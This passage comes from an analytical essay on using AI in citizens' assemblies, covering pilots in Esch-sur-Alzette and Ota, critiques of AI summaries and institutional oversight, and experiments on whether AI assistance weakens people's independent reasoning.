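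The members had further chances to correct the text. *Recommendations & final report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026) describes how the members turned the results of each thematic session into guiding ideas and then into draft recommendations, which they revised after the city administration commented on what was feasible. In the final vote, they could agree, note a minor concern or raise a serious objection. The facilitation company did much of the synthesis between sessions, including working out when people had made the same point in different languages.

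MacDonald-Nelson and Terry think the tool helped members see their contributions reflected back in their own words and took pressure off the facilitators. These are impressions they wrote while the assembly was still running, and they give no survey results. They also work for DemocracyNext, which helped design the assembly. Members might have felt just as well represented by a careful human note-taker. The University of Luxembourg is responsible for evaluating the assembly independently.

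Even a perfect record of the discussion would cover only the people who took part. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), which is otherwise enthusiastic about Dembrane, points out that better analysis does not make an unrepresentative group representative.

### Ota City: finding one's own point in the proposal

Ota, a Japanese city north of Tokyo, used Plural Reality's tools, including Cartographer (known in Japan as Baisoku Kaigi), in a four-session assembly on support for families with children between November 2025 and January 2026. According to the second session's minutes (Ota City, 2025), residents answered 15 questions on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Cartographer wrote each resident a report on their views and let them compare their views with other people's. Residents then discussed the issues in small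 groups.

According to the minutes from Ota City (2026), the coordinator, a municipal official named Maeda, used AI to analyse the earlier discussions and drafted three proposals. At the fourth session, he asked the ten residents present to check whether the draft included their views. They could also discuss changes with another AI tool, which would send him their suggestions. The city promised to post the final version for everyone to check once more before it went to the mayor.

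Residents did find things to correct. One thought the phrase "high-quality services" was too vague and wanted the text to mention parents who could not get a paediatrician's appointment when they needed one. Others could see their influence on the text. In December, a parent described carrying a heavy battery for a child's suction machine, and the January draft called for power sockets in parks and public buildings. The power sockets are good evidence of ownership, because anyone can trace the point from the discussion to the text. One resident was pleased, and surprised, at how much attention disabled children's needs had received.

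It is less clear who decided what to leave out. Maeda told the residents that including every opinion would make the proposal too complicated for the city to act on, so he and the AI had already left out some opinions before the residents saw the draft. Residents could restore a missing point by sending corrections, but only if they noticed it was missing.

The city asked participants about the AI on a very small scale, with nine people comparing the digital proposal sheet after the third session with the paper one from the session before. Ota City (2026) published their comments. Some said the AI had made it easier to organise their thoughts, one saw little difference, and one felt that typing on a phone had made their answers shorter and more abstract. At the end, one resident said that quiet time with the phone had helped them stay calm, and a returning participant found it easier to reach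 a shared view than the year before. Another said they were left feeling indignant although everyone else seemed pleased, but the minutes do not include a reason.

These comments come from the people who kept attending. Of the 23 who signed up, 16 attended the first session, 13 the second, 9 the third and 10 the last. One participant complained that the opinions increasingly came from those who found it easy to attend. There is no sign that the AI drove anyone away, but nobody seems to have asked the people who left why they did.

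Shutaro Aoyama, who founded Plural Reality, gives a more dramatic account in *People Don't Know What They Want*, in which 20 residents go from silence to three concrete proposals in a single session. The city's minutes show that the proposals took shape over four sessions. At the turning point of Aoyama's story, a woman says firmly that school lunches have got worse. Maeda, a human facilitator, asks whether that is a fact or an impression, and after some thought she says it is an impression. The AI's questions had already shown that the group disagreed about the lunches, but it was Maeda's question that changed the discussion.

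Aoyama is critical of his own product. In an earlier version, the AI exchanged a few messages with a person, told them what they meant and drafted a proposal for them. Users loved it, but he came to see it as "ventriloquism with good UX", because it was so pleasant to use that people mistook the software's words for their own. In the current version, the AI can ask questions and challenge people, but they have to write the final position themselves. He doesn't claim this solves the problem, because the choice and order of the questions also shape the answers.

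His experience suggests that satisfaction surveys can mislead. Users loved the version that did most of their thinking, so a survey asking whether they felt represented would probably have favoured it.

### The "plastic wrap" complaint

Many practitioners object less to errors in AI summaries than to how participants react to them. Chwalisz and colleagues report that when a group is shown a language model's list of themes from its transcripts, headed "what you said", some facilitators notice an "instant lacklustreness", as people sense that someone has taken their work away. Zakia Elvang, of the Danish organisation We Do Democracy, describes a "layer of plastic wrap" between participants and what they have produced, which they can still see but no longer feel is theirs.

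Suppose that members have written their concerns about the high street on cards, and one card reads "disabled drivers need to park near the chemist". If the card is filed under parking, it becomes one more motorist's request and may lose to cleaner air, whereas under access it is about whether some residents can use the street at all. Members who sort the cards themselves have to argue about where it belongs, and one member may learn why it matters to another. An AI would choose a heading in a second, perhaps a good one, but the members wouldn't learn this from each other.

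There is some evidence for the complaint. The German respondents were wary of AI in this kind of task, although they were judging a description of it. The Dutch association that dropped Polis did not recognise the consensus the tool reported. Participants in the Habermas Machine study preferred statements that drew on their own critiques.

Other reports are more positive. In Esch, the facilitators thought the summaries helped members work together. In Ota, one resident found it instructive to watch the AI pull the discussion together. These reports are as informal as the complaints, and people on both sides have something at stake. Facilitators may want to protect a skill that AI threatens to replace, and those who agreed to try a new tool may want it to succeed. Chwalisz's co-authors include a co-founder of Dembrane, though the paper criticizes the kind of product he sells.

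Both sides could be right, because the summaries played different roles. Members in Esch were expected to correct the text they received, while the complaint is about a text presented as a finished result. If so, timing also matters. A group that has already argued about its themes can use an AI's version to spot what it has missed, but one that sees the AI's version first may only tidy it up.

Human staff can also take over work that citizens could do themselves. In the European Citizens' Panels, which the European Commission convenes to advise it, facilitators summarised and categorised members' contributions in a large database. The organisers then analysed the data, merged the groups' proposals and produced the set on which members voted. Oleart and Palomo Hernández describe this process and point out that facilitators' and translators' biases can influence the outcome. AI would make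 such a system faster and cheaper, but staff were already doing much of the sorting for members.

The complaint would not be hard to test. An assembly with 12 tables could randomly assign four to sort their own comments, four to correct an AI summary and four to receive a finished one. A week later, organisers could ask every member to explain why the recommendations took the form they did and name the points that had been disputed. If the complaint is right, people who did the work themselves should be better at this. Twelve tables would be too few for a firm answer, but several assemblies could use the same design.

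### Who owns the process

Members can correct every sentence of a summary and still have no say over why they were convened, who chose the tool or what happens to the recommendations. Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who object to treating democratic problems as technical ones, think the debate about AI distracts from these questions and from whether the assembly should exist in its present form. They suspect institutions use citizens' panels to make their policies look democratic, and that technology companies have a similar interest in sponsoring deliberation. Consultants who sell assemblies will also adopt AI because it makes their work easier, whether or not it benefits the members.

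They base part of this on European panels they attended in 2023. At one, on virtual worlds, organisers gave members headsets so that they could meet as avatars. The headsets made it harder for older and less technically confident people to take part, and the online session took place almost entirely by ordinary video call. At another, on studying and training abroad, organisers tried to encourage empathy by using the image generator DALL-E to turn members' written descriptions of the people the policy should help into realistic portraits. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel.

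The portraits are a small but telling use of AI, because recruiting more women of colour would have given the panel their views as well as their faces. Still, these are observations by two critics of the panels, who did not measure how the pictures affected the discussion. Oleart and Palomo Hernández also find it unsurprising that the virtual worlds panel ended with business-friendly recommendations, but they do not show that the headsets influenced them.

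Some critics charge that AI cuts out political organisations and leaves people to take part as isolated individuals. They would rather connect citizens with parties, unions and social movements, which can keep up the pressure after an assembly ends. But AI does not have to bypass such organisations. Aoyama helped to build a system for Team Mirai, a new Japanese party, in which people discussed its manifesto one to one with an AI and worked out specific changes. During 17 days of the 2025 upper house campaign they submitted 9,688 proposals, of which the party adopted 346, or about one in 28. The proposals were public, so people could see what became of theirs. This partly answers the first charge but does less to answer the second, since each person was talking to an AI.

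The other institutional worry is whether public bodies are competent to govern AI. Weinberg's (2026) Carnegie Endowment article, *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, is much more hopeful about what AI could do, but argues that they are not equipped to govern it. They often lack staff who can evaluate a tool, and they often write contracts with safeguards they cannot enforce and give up or neglect their right to audit the software. Election technology has international monitoring norms, but AI for deliberation has no comparable standard.

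The pilots in Esch and Ota illustrate the dependence he describes. In Esch, a co-founder of Dembrane sat with the lead facilitator during the sessions to make sure the tool was working. In Ota, Plural Reality's staff introduced the tools and explained them to residents. This is sensible for a first trial, and the companies seem to have been helpful. But a council that needs the supplier present is not in a good position to judge whether the supplier's summaries are fair.

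Weinberg wants public bodies to return every AI synthesis to participants for correction before it reaches decision-makers, and to show people how the system classified what they said. He would also have independent testers check whether a tool preserves minority views as well as human summarisers do, and bar it from public use if it does not. This test is probably the most useful of his proposals, because no participant in a consultation of 10,000 people can tell whether the summary has left out the views of 200 others. His claim that the tools for good large-scale deliberation already exist is less convincing. His own article lists summaries that exaggerate agreement, misstate what people said and favour the majority's language, and these are failures of the tools as well as of the institutions.

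### How much of the field evidence has a comparison group

None of the assemblies and panels described here had a comparison group. The closest was in Ota, where nine residents compared the AI tool with a paper sheet they had used three weeks earlier. But by the time they used the tool, they had also heard a talk and taken part in another discussion, so they may have had a clearer idea of what they wanted to say.

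Taniguchi and Takenaka's (2025) study of a workshop in the Japanese town of Higashikagura has the same problem. Residents, mostly of middle-school age, used ChatGPT to imagine the town in 2050. They began by talking about everyday problems and, after questioning ChatGPT, moved on to ideas for the future that combined its answers with their own. They might have made the same shift after an hour's conversation with a good teacher. The study had no comparison group that did this, so we can't tell how many of the ideas they owed to the AI.

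The Turku experiment has comparison groups, but its findings on the AI are not yet available. The randomised evidence so far on whether AI discourages people from taking part comes from Germans who imagined doing so. Evidence from real assemblies covers people who had already agreed to take part.

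## Whether citizens reason better or worse once the AI is gone

Assembly members can trust an AI and recognise their own views in its summaries without becoming better at weighing a policy for themselves, and they might even become worse at it. This matters because most of their political life takes place outside the assembly, where nobody gives them a facilitator or a checked summary.

### Krakauer's test

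In the Nautilus essay *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, sorts tools by what happens when people have to manage without them. He calls the abacus a complementary tool because expert users learn to picture the beads and calculate in their heads. He calls calculators and satellite navigation competitive tools because they improve people's results only while people have them. People who lose them are "no better than when we started".

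Chwalisz and colleagues adopt this test for AI in assemblies but change the definition, calling a tool complementary if the ability persists after the tool is gone and competitive if the ability degrades. An AI that leaves members exactly as good at weighing evidence as when they arrived would be complementary under this definition, but Krakauer would call it competitive because they have learned nothing. John Danaher, in a commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, finds Krakauer's terms imprecise and suggests that people without a competitive tool are "no better (and possibly worse)".

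To measure how AI affects assembly members' reasoning, researchers need to compare them with people who deliberated without AI, as well as with their own starting point, because deliberating is supposed to teach people something. Suppose members score 50 out of 100 on a reasoning test beforehand. They would score 60 after an assembly without AI, but they score 55 after one with it. A before-and-after comparison would show that they improved, but not that they improved half as much as they would have without AI.

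### Seven capacities

Chwalisz and colleagues apply the test to seven abilities they call deliberative muscles, because they think people strengthen them through use and lose them without it. For each ability, the table gives one use of AI they expect to strengthen it and one they expect to substitute for it.

| Capacity | What members do | Strengthening use | Substituting use |
|---|---|---|---|
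| Self-reflection | Examine their own values and stay open to changing their minds | Questions that bring out tensions in a member's own thinking | A chatbot that guesses a member's position from demographic data |
| Reasoning | Judge evidence and competing claims | Dense briefings turned into podcasts or videos | An AI that weighs the claims for them |
| Dialogue | Listen, respond and give reasons | Live translation and captions | An AI that writes a member's contribution |
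| Vulnerability | Share feelings and tolerate conflict | A warning that the group has not faced a strong objection | Software that softens harsh language before others see it |
| Collaboration | Turn individual views into a shared judgement | A rough summary for the group to revise | A finished summary of "what you said" |
| Imagination | Picture alternatives clearly enough to discuss them | A searchable record of what other places have tried | Asking an AI what the future could look like |
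| Facilitation | Guide a discussion fairly | Private tips for a novice facilitator | An AI moderator that decides who speaks |

Chwalisz and colleagues admit that many of these technologies have not been tested this way, so in the table they predict whether each one is likely to strengthen or replace citizens' reasoning.

Suppose members want to know whether closing the high street would hurt the shops. If an AI reads the studies and reports that it would not, members can quote that conclusion but have not practised judging a study. An AI could instead help them question a retail expert. If 40 members write 60 questions and the expert has time for 12, the AI could merge the duplicates and cut the list down, while members still think of the questions and judge the answers. Chwalisz and colleagues say that citizens also still prioritise the questions, but an AI that reduces 60 questions to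 12 has done some of the prioritising. Members could keep that step by voting on the merged list.

Collaboration is harder to protect because a finished list of themes, the kind that facilitators complain about, is so convenient. Dembrane, the company whose tool Esch-sur-Alzette used, is trying another approach, which draws the group's arguments as a branching network. Similar arguments sit close together, those that combine several topics sit near the centre, and unusual ones sit at the edges. Members explore the network and decide what it means. This leaves them more to do, though the layout can also influence their judgement. If only Eve has mentioned getting to the chemist in a wheelchair, her point will sit at the edge, where others could mistake it for a minor one.

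Krakauer's test would be much the same in both cases. A few months later, the same people would work without AI on a new question, using a stack of studies or comment cards.

### A year after an automated discussion

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest follow-up of a deliberation with automated moderation. In September 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy by video in 104 small groups. They received balanced briefing material and could question panels of competing experts. A separate sample of 661 people from the same national panel only filled in the surveys. Both samples took the surveys in August 2021, late September 2021 and October 2022, shortly before the congressional elections.

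The moderator ran on Stanford's online platform. It gave each speaker in the queue 45 seconds, nudged people who had not spoken, intervened when members used uncivil language and took the group through an agenda of proposals with initial arguments for and against. At key points it asked members whether they had discussed a proposal enough. Fishkin and colleagues call the platform "AI-assisted" rather than "AI facilitated" because members made such decisions themselves. A conversational LLM can also discuss the policy, write a summary or suggest a compromise, which this moderator did not do.

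Deliberators changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions, mostly towards more action on climate change. On many issues, Republican support for action rose from about 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more. The control group's views hardly changed.

A year later, deliberators who considered climate important to their vote were more likely to want a Democratic Congress. Among people who ranked it as the most important issue, the difference between deliberators and the control group was 10 per cent. Deliberators who still thought it unimportant were 23 per cent less likely to want one than similar people in the control group. Within the control group, the importance people gave to climate made little difference to this preference. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that deliberation made people more likely to vote according to their policy priorities. They also found that people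 who became more worried, better informed or more convinced about climate change during the deliberation tended to give it more weight in their vote a year later.

That is an impressive result for one weekend online, but there are two reasons for caution. First, Fishkin and colleagues asked people which party they wanted to control Congress but did not observe how they voted. Second, they measured how important climate change was to people after the deliberation. A deliberator who called it unimportant had already heard the case for action, while someone in the control group who said the same might never have given it much thought. Adjusting for party and earlier views may not remove this difference.

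The follow-up is also about climate rather than reasoning in general. As a check, Fishkin and colleagues repeated the voting analysis for crime and threats to democracy, which the groups had not discussed, and deliberation made no difference. This supports their claim that discussing climate caused the effect, but it gives no sign that people had learned to connect their priorities with their vote on other issues. Similarly, the effects of Enríquez's Socratic AI had partly faded after a month and hardly spread to other topics.

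The experiment had no groups with human moderators, so it cannot separate the software's effects from those of the briefing, the experts and the conversation. It is good evidence that deliberation with a very limited automated moderator can have lasting effects. An AI that also summarises and drafts takes over different work, so its effects might be quite different.

Chwalisz and colleagues would still count the Stanford platform's time limits as substitution. Some people need longer to make a point, two members may want to trade quick questions, and people sometimes burst into tears in assemblies. Chwalisz and colleagues also think democracies need more citizens who can facilitate. Members who decide for themselves when to move on get some practice at facilitating, but they don't learn to notice a quiet neighbour if the software does it for them.

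### Experiments that take the AI away

Cognitive offloading means leaving mental work to a tool instead of doing it oneself. The clearest experiments on its harms come from mathematics and reading. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026; not the team that developed the quieter facilitator) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. Some participants could consult GPT-5 while they worked through a set of problems, and the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so skipping a problem was a sign of giving up.

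| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no AI | Effect (d) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but anyone with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the AI, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short screening test before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The best estimate for fractions is therefore a small effect.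 The reading result is larger, but it comes from 168 people and is much less precise.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent who said they mainly asked it for answers went on to solve 65 per cent of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had worked without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so perhaps the more determined ones asked for hints. Hints would count as complementary under Chwalisz and colleagues' definition, but Krakauer would want to see some improvement first.

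Chwalisz and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that offloading atrophies reasoning. This goes too far, because ten or fifteen minutes is very little time for an ability to decline, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately. A simpler explanation is that people who worked alone had just practiced on a dozen problems. Liu and colleagues also suggest two possible reasons why people who used AI gave up sooner. Instant answers may make ordinary effort feel slow, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can manage. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days.

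Longer studies in education point in a similar direction. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 48 per cent higher in practice but 17 per cent lower in an exam without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. The paper's own study covers millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It links generative AI to less time spent on mathematics problems and less knowledge gained from them. The study compared problems that AI could easily solve with those it could not, and supervised with unsupervised work, rather than assigning anyone to use AI.

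Some evidence is positive. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, pooled 12 studies of LLMs that personalise learning. They raised students' theoretical knowledge by about half a standard deviation, a medium effect. Results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from substantial harm to a very large benefit, and the reviewers rate their certainty as very low. These LLMs were also built to teach, unlike AI that gives people the answer.

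### Summaries and shallow knowledge

Assembly members learning about a policy have more in common with the people studied by Melumad and Yun (2025) in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. Across seven experiments with 10,462 participants, most learned about a practical subject, such as growing vegetables, from either an LLM such as ChatGPT or ordinary Google results, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used the LLM wrote shorter, less factual and more generic advice. Readers who did not know which tool the writers had used found the LLM users' advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

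Melumad and Yun tested whether the difference arose because the LLM gave people less varied information. They ran an experiment in which both groups saw the same facts, and the difference remained. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad says the likely cause is that people using web links have to interpret and combine the sources themselves.

The researchers also tried adding live web links to the AI's answers, but this did not help because people who already had a summary weren't motivated to open the sources. That is discouraging for an assembly that hopes to make its AI expert safe by showing references. Members would probably need a reason to open the sources, such as having to explain one study to the rest of the table.

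### What surveys can and cannot add

Two widely cited studies surveyed people about their habits without assigning anyone to use AI. One of them, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Their effort also seemed to shift from doing the task to checking and adapting the AI's output. These findings rely on self-reports, and an easy task may lead someone both to trust the AI more and to check it less.

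Gerlich (2025) surveyed and interviewed 666 people for *AI Tools in Society*. According to Educators Technology (2026), AI use had a strong negative correlation with critical thinking (−0.68), and people aged 17 to 25 relied on AI most and had the lowest scores. The statistical analysis is consistent with AI use leading people to offload their thinking, which then weakens their critical thinking. But the same pattern could also appear if people who dislike effortful thinking use AI more, and younger people may differ in other ways.

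Gerlich followed this with an experiment, *From Offloading to Engagement* (2025), in which 150 people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom wrote about the advantages and disadvantages of democracy three times: alone, with ChatGPT 4.0, and with ChatGPT after training in a five-step method. The method has people think before they consult the AI, use it for specific research, build their own argument, criticise it and reflect again. Using ChatGPT improved the quality of people's reasoning only after the training, which also reduced offloading.

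This is encouraging, but everyone had the AI in the trained condition, so the experiment cannot show what they could do without it. The five steps might also have helped people who had no AI at all. The order of the tasks is unclear too, because Gerlich reports both varying it and having everyone begin alone and finish with the trained condition. If everyone did finish with the trained condition, they had already answered the same question twice that hour.

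### From individuals to groups

Reading a briefing and writing a recommendation are quite like the tasks in these experiments, so at least some of the findings probably carry over. But people in a group have to answer one another, while Melumad and Yun's participants were not asked to defend their gardening advice. An assembly member who repeats an AI's conclusion about shop income may face a shopkeeper who disagrees, and Mercier and Sperber would expect this to get the member thinking. A group can therefore make up for some offloading, provided its members know or believe different things. If they have all read the same AI summary, there may be nobody to object.

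Group work can also hide weak individual reasoning. A person solving fractions alone either finds the answer or doesn't, but an assembly can write an excellent recommendation, with or without AI, even if half its members contributed nothing. Scoring only the group's text would miss this.

Members also get less exposure to AI in an assembly than outside it. An assembly might use AI for a few hours over six weekends, while many members use chatbots every day, so I expect daily use to affect their habits much more. The main risk from AI in an assembly is probably that members miss a chance to practise working through a policy with strangers, which few people get to do elsewhere. The month-long study in which people became worse at spotting fake news without the AI is a reason to take lasting harm seriously too, though the study was small and its participants worked alone.

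### The calculator objection

People can lose a skill and still be better off overall. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that a calculator may weaken mental arithmetic while opening up more advanced mathematics. Similarly, an AI that sorts 400 comments in a minute could give members an afternoon to argue about whether cleaner air justifies a longer journey for disabled residents. Members often reach that harder question late, when they are tired.

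I think this objection is right about some tasks, such as typing up notes, which doesn't make anyone a better citizen. Whether it is right about sorting ideas depends on whether members need that skill to weigh one another's reasons. Liu and colleagues point out that students who have not mastered fractions cannot get far with algebra, and members who have never compared the comments may not know enough about one another's reasons to weigh them. Lee and colleagues cite an old problem with automation, that people who leave routine work to a machine lose the practice they need when something unusual goes wrong. A member who has never sorted comments may be poor at noticing when the AI has sorted them badly.

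The objection also depends on organisers spending the saved time on harder work. They might end the assembly a day earlier instead, particularly if they bought the AI to save money.

### The missing experiment

Li and colleagues did take their reflector away before people talked, and found a modest short-term gain, but the discussion followed within minutes and was on the same topic. None of the experiments with AI facilitators or the Habermas Machine brought people back to deliberate on something new without AI. An experiment that did so could work like this:

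1. Everyone has a short unaided discussion, which provides a starting score.
2. Researchers randomly assign people to groups of five, and each group to an AI facilitator that also drafts summaries, a trained human facilitator, or no help. All groups get the same briefing and the same amount of time to discuss the high street.
3. A month later, everyone returns to discuss a new topic, such as whether to merge the town's libraries. They meet in a room without phones, AI or a facilitator, in new groups made up of people who had the same kind of help.
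4. People who don't know which help anyone had score the transcripts.

The last discussion needs to run without a facilitator, because a good one would draw out the quiet members in every group and hide whether anyone had learned to do it. Human facilitation should be tested the same way, because Chwalisz and colleagues note that a person who does all the facilitating can also leave a group no better able to run its own discussion.

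People should do the scoring. They could use the DQI to rate the discussion, but the experiment also needs tests that participants can't pass just by phrasing things politely. Each member could look for an error planted in the new briefing and state the best argument of someone they disagreed with. Each group could sort a stack of comments and explain its headings. To test the calculator objection fairly, researchers should also score how well groups handle the hard trade-off at the end, because AI groups might be worse at sorting comments but better at handling the trade-off.

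The experiment would be expensive. Treating each group's score as one observation, researchers would need about 63 groups with each kind of help, or 945 people in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium difference (d = 0.5) between two kinds. For a difference of 0.3, about the size of Li and colleagues' gain, they would need about 175 groups each, or more than 2,600 people. Some participants would not return, and if those who had relied on the AI were more likely to drop out, the comparison would be biased in the same way as the first fractions experiment, so researchers should pay well for the return visit.

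If people who had the AI reasoned better afterwards than those who had no help, but worse than those who had a human facilitator, a city that can afford facilitators should keep them, and a village that cannot might reasonably use the AI. Repeating the study after a year would be valuable, although the AI would be out of date by then. Researchers could limit that problem by testing how people and the AI divide the work, such as who sorts the comments, rather than testing a particular product.
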